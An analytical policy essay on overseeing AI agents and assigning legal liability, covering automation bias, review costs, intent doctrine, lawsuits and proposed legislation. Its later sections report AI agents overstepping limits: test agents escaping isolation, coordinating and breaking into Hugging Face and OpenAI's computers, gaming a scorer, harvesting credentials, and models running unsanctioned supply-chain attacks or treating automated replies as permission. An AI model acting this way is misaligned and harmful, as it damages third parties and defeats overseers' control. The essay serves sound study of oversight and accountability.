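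The bill's author plans to reintroduce it, but a looser limit has become law. AB 1979, in force from January 2027, bars health providers from using AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It also requires providers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional exercises independent judgment. Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 2575, that would have protected health workers from retaliation when they declined to follow the software. Holland & Knight report that he thought its standard of proof was impractical. Reviewers are less likely to disagree with the system if they fear losing their jobs for it, so the value of AB 1979 will depend partly on protections it does not contain.

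### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Medical experiments give the clearest numbers on over-trust. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each X-ray was shown with a rating attributed to an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise helped, but even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

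Radiologists may behave differently at work than in a study, and they would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong so often. Reviewers might be less watchful with a real tool that rarely makes errors, though this experiment cannot show that. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review, pooled studies that compared clinicians with and without software advice. Those who received wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those who received none. The same literature mostly found that the software improved decisions overall, because it was right more often than it was wrong.

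People may not trust machines any more than they trust other advisers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands, including civil servants, to make decisions with advice. Some believed the advice came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow it. This eases the worry that people defer to machines in particular, but a reviewer who defers to any confident adviser is still a poor safeguard.

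The evidence on agents comes mostly from companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved all requests automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is reasonable for writing code, where a bad change is usually easy to undo, but it would be a worse way to supervise payments.

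An approval rate of 93% does not show that users have stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and the user refuses 70. If she reads carefully, she may refuse all 20 harmful requests and 50 that she disliked for other reasons. If she refuses at random, she will stop one or two of the harmful ones. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator who wants to know whether approval works has to find out how many of the harmful requests users refuse.

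*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers this problem under the AI Act, where authorities could use a simple checklist or an expensive empirical test of how well people oversee the system. A checklist would confirm that the screen warns reviewers about automation bias. An empirical test could insert wrong flags like Daniel's into the queue and count how many the reviewers let through. The test is worth its cost when the decisions are serious, because a company can satisfy a checklist even if its reviewers approve wrong flags.

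### The cost of looking

A fast AI agent can take more actions than a person has time to review carefully. If an agent takes 2,000 consequential actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 16 hours and 40 minutes. At $30 an hour, that costs $500 a day, or 25 cents an action, which is worth paying to check a $3,000 furniture order but not a box of pens. One person working eight hours without a break could spend about 14 seconds on each action. With only an hour a day, the reviewer would have less than two seconds per action, too little time to read what they are approving.

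Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, warned a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the speed and volume of AI agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The subcommittee was discussing the attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, too many for any team to approve each action.

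SB 947 largely avoids this difficulty because firings are rare. A company that dismisses 40 employees a year and spends three hours checking each case needs 120 hours of review, about three working weeks. Patient screening happens far more often, which is one reason the cost of review troubled Newsom in the bill that covered it but not in SB 947. Before voting, a legislature can estimate how many decisions a rule would cover.

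For busier agents, the most common suggestion is that a person approve only irreversible actions. Singapore's framework already uses reversibility to decide where people should step in. In Anthropic's study of agents' autonomy, only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share held for the agent above, a person would have 16 actions a day to approve, which would take less than three hours at ten minutes each. The share would probably be higher among actions already chosen for being consequential. Anthropic also relied on its own model to label the actions, often without the whole context. Actions that are each easy to undo can also add up to something irreversible, as when an agent copies a customer list in small pieces.

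Sampling is cheaper but does something different. The manager checks a random selection of the agent's actions after they have happened, so she can correct a habit but cannot prevent the first loss. If she checks a share $s$ of all actions and recognises a bad one with probability $d$ when she sees it, her chance of catching at least one of $k$ bad actions is

$$P = 1 - (1 - sd)^k$$

Suppose she checks 5% of the 2,000 actions, which takes 50 minutes, and the agent makes 60 bad purchases. If she recognises every bad purchase she sees, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she recognises half, the chance falls to 78%, and if she recognises one in ten, to 26%. Her chance of catching a single disastrous payment is at most 5%. Sampling therefore suits actions that are frequent, small and reversible. Like approval, it needs reviewers who can recognise a mistake.

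People can also decide in advance what to allow. A manager who approves a $3,000 cap and a list of suppliers makes one decision instead of 20. Anthropic found in 2025 that confining its coding agent to a sealed-off part of the computer cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent could act there without asking. The remaining requests are fewer and more important, so users have more reason to read them.

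Companies can have another model do some of the approving, as Painter describes. Anthropic's automatic mode uses one to block risky actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's own tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. This is much better than switching approval off, and may be better than relying on a tired user. But it would not satisfy a law that requires a human to approve, and legislators should not count it as human approval, because a person's only part in it is to turn it on.

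### If the system might mislead the reviewer

Legislators can adopt any of these rules without deciding whether AI systems have goals. A person must approve a payment, or corroborate a dismissal, whatever caused the software to propose it. As with the $3,000 spending cap, legislators can vote for the same wording for different reasons.

The reviewer's work does change if the system's output might mislead her. Suppose the purchasing agent writes "cheapest of 12 quotes" beside the order when it obtained only three. A reviewer who trusts the summary will check whether $2,990 is under the limit, and approve. She can discover the problem only by asking for the quotes themselves or telephoning a supplier. Similarly, Daniel's manager will not find the missing leave in anything the software shows her. If the system is faulty in how it produces or selects evidence, that evidence cannot protect the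 reviewer from the fault.

She does not need to know why the summary is wrong to take the first step, which is to check it against something that did not pass through the agent. The agent may have lost count, or the model may have continued the text the way such summaries usually go, as the role-play view would suggest. A supplier may have planted an instruction on its website. An agent with a goal of its own may have written whatever would get the order approved.

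How much checking is enough depends on why the agent makes errors. If they come from carelessness, the error rate a reviewer finds this month is a fair guide to next month's, and she can check less as the record improves. If the agent adapts its behaviour to get past her, a clean record may mean only that it has learned which orders she reads closely. She can remove that advantage by waiting until the agent has acted and then choosing at random which actions to check. Random checks do not help if the agent makes bad orders look good, which lowers $d$ in the formula above. She must then spend longer on each action and rely more on outside sources. How much longer depends on how likely she thinks such behaviour is, so people who disagree about machine goals may allow different amounts of time.

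A legislature can still write the minimum into law without settling that question. SB 947 would have protected Daniel better if it had required the reviewer to consult at least one relevant source that the software had neither produced nor used. For the purchasing agent, a price that the manager gets directly from another supplier would be enough. Getting one takes her a few minutes and could have saved her $790 on a $2,990 order.

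## How can the law assign blame when no one intended the harm?

A manager who checks her agent's orders protects her own company's money, but an agent can also harm people who never agreed to deal with it. Suppose a furniture seller lists 20 chairs for $2,990. The purchasing agent finds a staff password in a file the seller left on a public web page, logs in to the pricing system, cuts the price to $2,200 and places the order. The seller loses $790 and pays a security firm $6,000 to find out what happened.

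If a human buyer had done this, a prosecutor could charge him. But the manager only asked for chairs, her company only rented the software, and the vendor that built the agent has never heard of the seller. The example is plausible. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI has admitted that its agents used exposed credentials to get past outside organisations' access controls.

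### What intent does in law

Courts cannot observe what a person intended, so they infer it from what the person said and did. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has therefore never simply described someone's state of mind, and that the law uses it for practical purposes. In contract law, it separates binding promises from idle talk. In the 1954 case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had seemed serious.

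In criminal law, intent helps determine how much blame a person deserves. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, ranks four states of mind. The manager would act with purpose if she told the agent to break in, and with knowledge if she was practically certain that it would. She would be reckless if she was aware of a serious risk and ran it anyway, and negligent if she missed a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

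Some harmful people go free because prosecutors have to prove a guilty state of mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think the best justification for this requirement is human liberty. They cite *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot convict someone of making online threats unless he was at least reckless, meaning he knew people might well take his words as threats of violence and sent them anyway. Without that requirement, people might keep lawful opinions to themselves for fear of being prosecuted by mistake.

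In the case of the chairs, no human had a guilty state of mind, except perhaps through negligence. The requirement of a guilty mind is meant to protect innocent people, but it could end up protecting everyone who profits from an agent that breaks in.

### What a company has to know

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, generally requires knowing or intentional conduct. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites the Justice Department's instructions to prosecutors, who must show that the accused knew, when he entered the system, why he had no right to be there. Nobody at the manager's company knew about the password, so nobody there meets this test. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute for a charge over hacks like the one at Hugging Face.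 Sokhansanj (2026) writes in the subtitle of *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it does not solve the legal problem, because it replaces the agent with a person whose intentions the law recognises. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also told the senators that having to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of criminal law.

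Some lawyers think companies now know enough about the risk to be blamed when their AI agents hack someone. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney who advises on AI governance, said that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could claim not to have known that they might. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a company whose agents hack someone to a person who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage, not wanting it to hurt anyone but knowing that it could (AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026)).

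This argument is stronger for recklessness than for knowledge. Suppose the vendor's tests suggest that its agent breaks into a site once in every 10,000 orders, and customers place 50,000 orders a month. The vendor can be more than 99% sure that at least one break-in will happen next month, but it does not know which seller will suffer or what facts make any particular login unauthorised. Carmakers likewise know that some of their cars will kill people, but prosecutors do not charge them with murder for selling cars. The vendor is knowingly taking a risk, and whether that is a crime depends on how serious the risk is, what the vendor did about it and which statute applies. Participants in an October panel noted that recklessness is enough under some criminal statutes, and warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

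The seller could consider a civil suit instead under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. The cost of the investigation would take this seller over that threshold. But the seller would have to show that a person gained access intentionally, and the Ninth Circuit held in the Perplexity case that a tool does not count as a person.

### Two suits against OpenAI

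Two cases are testing whether existing law can hold a developer liable without proof that anyone there intended a break-in. In one, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face incident, relying on the state's computer-access and unfair competition laws. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission, not damages. LASST says that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit", and points to its technical report on the incident, its decision to slow development and a model it held back.

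California's computer-access law may present the same obstacle as the federal one, since Dickinson Wright lists it among laws that generally require knowing or intentional conduct. An injunction would simplify future cases. If a court ordered OpenAI to keep its agents out of other people's systems, an investigator could identify violations of the order from access records and permissions, and OpenAI could hardly claim it had not been warned.

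Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has taken a broader approach by suing both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. He is asking for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from harming Floridians with what he calls a "reckless, unacceptably risky product". Among other things, he wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable, and offering it to minors in Florida. Dickinson Wright treats the case mainly as consumer protection, which depends on what the company did and told customers. A judge could compare OpenAI's advertisements with its test results without mentioning the agents' aims.

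Florida's request to stop OpenAI from giving ChatGPT false human attributes does bring back the dispute about goals. If the chatbot tells a user that it wants to help her, a defender of the role-play view will say the statement is false because nothing behind the character wants anything. An interpretationist may say it is true. The judge could avoid the argument by listing the statements OpenAI must prevent, such as a claim to be a person.

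Dickinson Wright's account of the two suits, published on 9 November, reports no ruling in either.

### Judging the people behind the agent

Ayres and Balkin assume that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so they propose not looking for a guilty mind in the machine. They compare the programs to agents who act for other people and create risks. The law already has methods for dealing with actors whose intentions are missing or hard to prove, and Ayres and Balkin want to adapt two of those methods.

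One method is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, just as the law treats people as intending an injury if they know it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. The other is to apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

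For the break-in, this means examining what the vendor and the company did beforehand. Did the vendor test whether the agent would use a password it found? Did it block logins with credentials the customer had not supplied? Did the company give the agent open access to the web when access to three suppliers' order forms would have been enough? The answers would be in the test records and the agent's settings. A court could hold the vendor liable for poor design and the company for careless use, as it might treat the maker and the operator of a dangerous machine.

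Existing civil law can assign blame for some unintended harms. Courts can apply negligence rules to someone who releases a risky agent without reasonable safeguards, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over an AI chatbot to proceed. Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* describes an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would settle whether product liability applies to AI systems by classifying them as products. A company also cannot easily argue that its software acted alone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer, but the tribunal held the airline liable for what the chatbot had said.

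A rule of reasonable care can leave victims without compensation when everyone has been careful. Employers usually have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they supervised the employees well. If a human buyer had broken into the pricing system to save his employer money, the seller could probably have sued the employer without proving carelessness. If an AI agent does the same and the company took reasonable care, the seller gets nothing under this rule. Ayres and Balkin say that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent, but a general rule of reasonable care would sometimes let them do that.

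Strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of carelessness, would remove the advantage. Ayres and Balkin include it among their possible standards, and Ohm urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers. A vendor would still have a reason to take care, because each break-in it prevented would save it money. The main difficulty is that a seller who knows the vendor will pay has less reason to take staff passwords off its public pages, so the law would need to reduce the award when the victim was careless.

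The proposal depends much less on its premise about machine minds than its title suggests. An interpretationist who thinks the agent did intend to get into the pricing system can support the same duties, since they fall on people. Someone who believes that a program has goals can also accept Ayres and Balkin's argument that it has no liberty for the law to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That argument does not cover the people who build agents, who can be frightened out of doing useful work, and this matters more if the penalty is prison than if it is damages.

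Whether an AI has intentions does affect how much a copyright infringer may owe. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for "willful" infringement. Ayres and Balkin conclude that nobody can accuse a language model of infringing wilfully, because it lacks intentions. But suppose the purchasing agent reads a notice forbidding anyone to copy a catalogue and copies it anyway. An interpretationist could call that wilful, and would then have to say whether the company should pay the higher sum. Lawmakers can avoid the question by making the award depend only on what the company's staff knew.

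### Treating the agent's act as intentional

Gervais and Nay think that denying machines any intentions gives up too much. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of this denial, though Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, so there is no need to ask whether an AI system "really" has intentions. They think courts should instead ask whether to treat its conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and they propose factors for deciding this.

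The main precedent cited is the corporation. A corporation has no mind, but courts convict corporations of crimes by attributing to them what their employees did and knew. An AI agent would have a more limited status than a corporation because it would not become a legal person. The law would attribute its conduct to the people and companies it acts for.

This helps the seller when a claim requires intent, as fraud does. A court could treat the false price as a deliberate deception and attribute it to the company that sent the agent. The seller would not have to show that the company had been careless, so its position would be much the same as if a human buyer had cheated it. The decision would apply only to that claim, so if the company's insurance excluded harm it intended, the court could still hold that, for insurance purposes, nobody at the company intended the harm.

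Gervais and Nay say their argument does not depend on AI systems having consciousness, moral agency or subjective experience. But they do rely on evidence about behaviour, including two experiments that tested whether agents keep pursuing an objective after repeated failures and whether they invent negotiation strategies that nobody programmed. They also say it is a practical necessity to adopt Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational. Their approach is therefore easiest for an interpretationist to accept. A defender of the role-play view can accept it as a legal fiction of the kind that courts already use for companies. A representationalist may worry that judges will mistake an accident for a plan, since an agent can produce a log that looks purposeful without any inner state that represents the outcome.

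In the case of the chairs, the log would probably be enough to decide whether the act was deliberate. If the agent opened a page marked "staff only", tried the password, changed the price of the chairs it was about to buy and changed nothing else, a court could treat the act as deliberate whatever it thought about machine minds. The case would be harder if the agent had clicked on a link that logged it in automatically and then filled in every box on the page, including the price.

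The approach also works only if the harm can be traced to a person or company with money to pay for it. Gervais and Nay point out that in several US states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company owned the purchasing agent and had $50 in its account, attributing the break-in to it would do little to compensate the seller. Ferreira's rule that every agent must have an identifiable owner would help only if the law also made that owner pay.

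### Agents designed to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want to prevent illegal acts as well as assign blame for them. They argue that developers should design agents for high-stakes settings, such as government, to comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. These agents would refuse orders to break those laws. Earlier proposals involved translating a few rules into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language.

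The proposal would place legal duties directly on agents. This mainly requires that an agent can recognise that an action is illegal and then not do it, even though the proposal sounds like a claim that agents have minds. A tester can check for this ability by building a copy of a furniture shop, leaving a staff password in a public file and counting how often the agent uses it. An interpretationist and a defender of the role-play view would agree on what the count means. Buying office furniture may not be a high-stakes case, but an agent designed this way would have stopped at the login page, and the manager would have paid $2,990.

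If a hacking law forbids only intentional access, an agent that has no intentions can never break it, so a duty to obey that law would not restrict the agent. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act avoids this problem by treating a car's action as a traffic infraction if it would be one with a person in control, whatever that person was thinking. A law for agents could similarly forbid any login that would be unauthorised if a person had made it.

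Unclear laws are a harder problem. Federal judges disagreed about whether Perplexity's shopping assistant could lawfully use Amazon's site, so an agent designed to obey the hacking law could not have known whether it was allowed on the site. If it refuses whenever it has doubts, it will turn down many lawful purchases, but if it goes ahead, it will sometimes break the law even after careful consideration. Someone else will then have to pay, because software has no money. The law therefore has to place a duty on the agent's developer or user as well as on the agent.

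### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they introduced it, but their news release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses only the word "announced". The act was not law on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright wrote that no federal statute dealt specifically with liability for AI agents.

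According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the bill has separate rules for operators, who run agents, and developers. It would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent "that recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences.

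In MeriTalk's summary of the operators' rule, the word "recklessly" describes the agent. The existing statute punishes a person who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes damage, but in that offense the same person does both. If a statute assigned the recklessness to the agent, as the summary does, a court would have to decide whether the software had been reckless. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless person is aware of a serious risk and disregards it. An interpretationist might find awareness in a log showing that the agent read "staff only" and carried on. A representationalist would want evidence from inside the model, and a defender of the role-play view would say that nothing in the model could be aware of a risk. A criminal verdict could depend on which expert the jury believed.

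This reading would also be harsh on operators. Anyone who starts an agent on purpose knowingly runs it, so the manager would meet that part of the rule just by asking for chairs. The only fault left to prove would be the agent's.

Hawley's own description places the recklessness with companies and users. In a newspaper article before the hearing, quoted by MeriTalk, he wrote that companies would be liable "when they design the agents in a reckless fashion" and users when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". A rule worded like that would need no theory of machine minds. A court would ask whether the manager was aware of a serious risk that the agent would break into a site, perhaps because it had done so the month before, and used it anyway. Senators could get the same result by having the statute punish an operator "who recklessly runs an agent that causes damage".

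The developers' rule avoids this problem because testers can find out what an agent can do without knowing what goals it has, if any. "Reasonable safeguards" is also the kind of objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend. Since the incidents of 2026, few developers of advanced agents could claim they had no reason to know their products can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. For the purchasing agent, a court might ask whether the vendor had stopped it from logging in with passwords the customer did not supply.

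The harder question about developers is how much fault a criminal conviction should require. In his article, Hawley proposed letting prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The announced bill, as MeriTalk summarises it, adds developers who only had "reason to know", which is close to negligence. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". People who find this too severe could keep the negligence standard for damages and require recklessness or knowledge for prison. That choice concerns fairness to human defendants, and people who believe that agents have goals have no special reason to make it differently from people who don't.

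Supporters of the bill do not have to agree about how dangerous AI is either. A senator who fears that agents will develop dangerous goals and one who regards them as faulty products could both vote for it. At the September hearing, Hawley said he did not know whether warnings of an existential threat were accurate. He pressed for liability anyway, and complained of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He predicted that companies would take more care over how they train agents if they had to pay for the damage.

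They may still disagree about whether liability is enough. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so a senator who expects disasters has more reason to want rules that apply before an agent is released. At the October panel, speakers considered mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Opponents of the bill have other concerns. President Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and several Republicans at the hearing worried about falling behind China.

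### Who would answer for the chairs?

The seller's chances depend on the legal theory and on what the people involved did. In the table, the vendor built the agent, the company rents it and the manager gives it instructions.

| Approach | Everyone took reasonable care | The vendor had seen the agent use found passwords and did nothing | The manager told the agent to break in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act today | Nobody | Probably nobody | The manager |
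| Objective standards (Ayres and Balkin) | Nobody under reasonable care; the vendor or the company under strict liability | The vendor | The manager and probably the company; the vendor too if a reasonable design would have blocked it |
| Conduct treated as intentional (Gervais and Nay) | The company, for civil claims that require intent | The company, and the vendor for its own carelessness | The manager and the company |
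| Law-following design (O'Keefe and colleagues) | The vendor, if the duty is to succeed and not only to try | The vendor | The manager, and the vendor because the agent should have refused |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, as summarised | The company, if the recklessness can be the agent's; otherwise nobody | The vendor | The manager or the company |

These approaches largely agree when a person gave the order. They disagree most when everyone took reasonable care, because someone still has to bear the $6,790 loss. The company got cheap chairs through the break-in, the vendor can best prevent another one, and the seller left its password on a public page. A legislature can weigh those facts without deciding what the agent wanted.

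Contracts may then move the cost again. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake. Those terms should not stop the seller from suing the vendor, because the seller never signed them. But the manager's company, which did, may end up paying for a fault that only the vendor could have found and fixed.

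## Do the limits hold when a system gets around them?

Fines and damages come after the harm, so a manager who sets a spending limit for her purchasing agent would rather it kept to the limit. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test, even though some had written in their reasoning that they were probably going beyond what OpenAI had asked for.

### What happened at Hugging Face

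OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a given program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, intending most of them to work alone and without internet access. To see what the models could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its customer products have.

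According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then entered Hugging Face's systems and took some private data, and later gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. An alert flagged odd activity on 19 July, and staff connected it the next day to the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

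Two staff members of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began.

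The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the explanation of why the agents under investigation acted as they did.

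### Two explanations of one breach

A judge could establish from documents that the agents exceeded their authority, because the task instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw in its target program and Hugging Face had not given anyone permission to enter its systems. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. The judge would not need that remark, which a defender of the role-play view might dismiss as something a character in a story about hackers would say.

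People who agree on the breach can still explain it differently. On one account, the agents pursued an assigned task badly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the required way. An agent given several days on an impossible task will try other routes, especially if its training rewarded shortcuts, as OpenAI found it had. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

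Several agents ended their runs early, or risked wrecking their own target program, to gather information that only other agents could use. This is evidence that the system had a goal of its own, because an agent that cared solely about its assigned task would have no reason to do it. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. An interpretationist could predict much of this behaviour by supposing that the agents wanted the group to succeed.

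The first account can explain that evidence. OpenAI had trained some of its models to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes the habit spread to agents that should have worked alone. Many of the volunteers had also written that their own attempt was already spoiled, because they had seen the answer by cheating and expected the automatic scorer to notice. They were wrong, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer. A representationalist could reasonably say that written reasoning does not settle which internal state drove the behaviour.

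Even the immediate motive is disputed. OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a primary driver, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Summarizing the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The two accounts lead to different expectations. Suppose a purchasing agent has $3,000 to buy 20 chairs, and it breaks into a supplier's system because no supplier sells a suitable chair for $150. If it was only pursuing its task badly, a realistic budget or permission to report failure should stop most of the break-ins. If it is disposed to gain access wherever it can, it may break in even with a generous budget, or after the manager cancels the order. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, a remedy that follows from the first account, and to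 distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

One of OpenAI's follow-up results fits either account. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Better instructions may have made the task clearer, or they may have suppressed a disposition that would return without them. A more informative experiment would give agents solvable tasks under the original conditions and count how many still looked for a way out. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones.

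Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and left instead of joining. One agent rejected another's proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. Agents running on the same model behaved in opposite ways in similar circumstances. A regulator can deal with this by asking how often a model's agents leave their scope, without needing a single verdict on what the model wants.

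### Counting how often agents leave their scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in a summary on its site dated 28 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will go on to use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack, on software outside the scope of its assignment, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

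To get these percentages, the testers needed a written scope, a record of what each agent did and a definition of a completed attack. They did not need to know whether Astra had a goal of its own, so all three camps would get the same 29.2%. The tests ran in a simulation with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off, so the figure does not estimate how often the public version would attack anyone.

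The wording of the scope was only part of the explanation. Help Net Security reports that AISI then limited the agents to a list of local systems, but Astra still completed some attacks on the simulated internet. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Whether those runs were unauthorised depends on who could give permission. A legislator could settle this by specifying that only a decision by a named person counts as approval.

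AISI learned the importance of a clear scope in August, when some agents in its own tests took action against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs, and had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. Most of the reported actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that access. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions, points out that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed.

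By contrast, in OpenAI's own simulation, built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also considers Astra better at staying within its authorised scope. These results and AISI's may both be correct, because ordinary coding work gives an agent few reasons to attack anyone, whereas AISI placed the models in a security test and removed the filters. A law that capped the rate of out-of-scope actions would have to specify the test, who runs it and which safeguards are in force. Otherwise, developers could choose the version in which their model looked best.

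### Laws on loss of control

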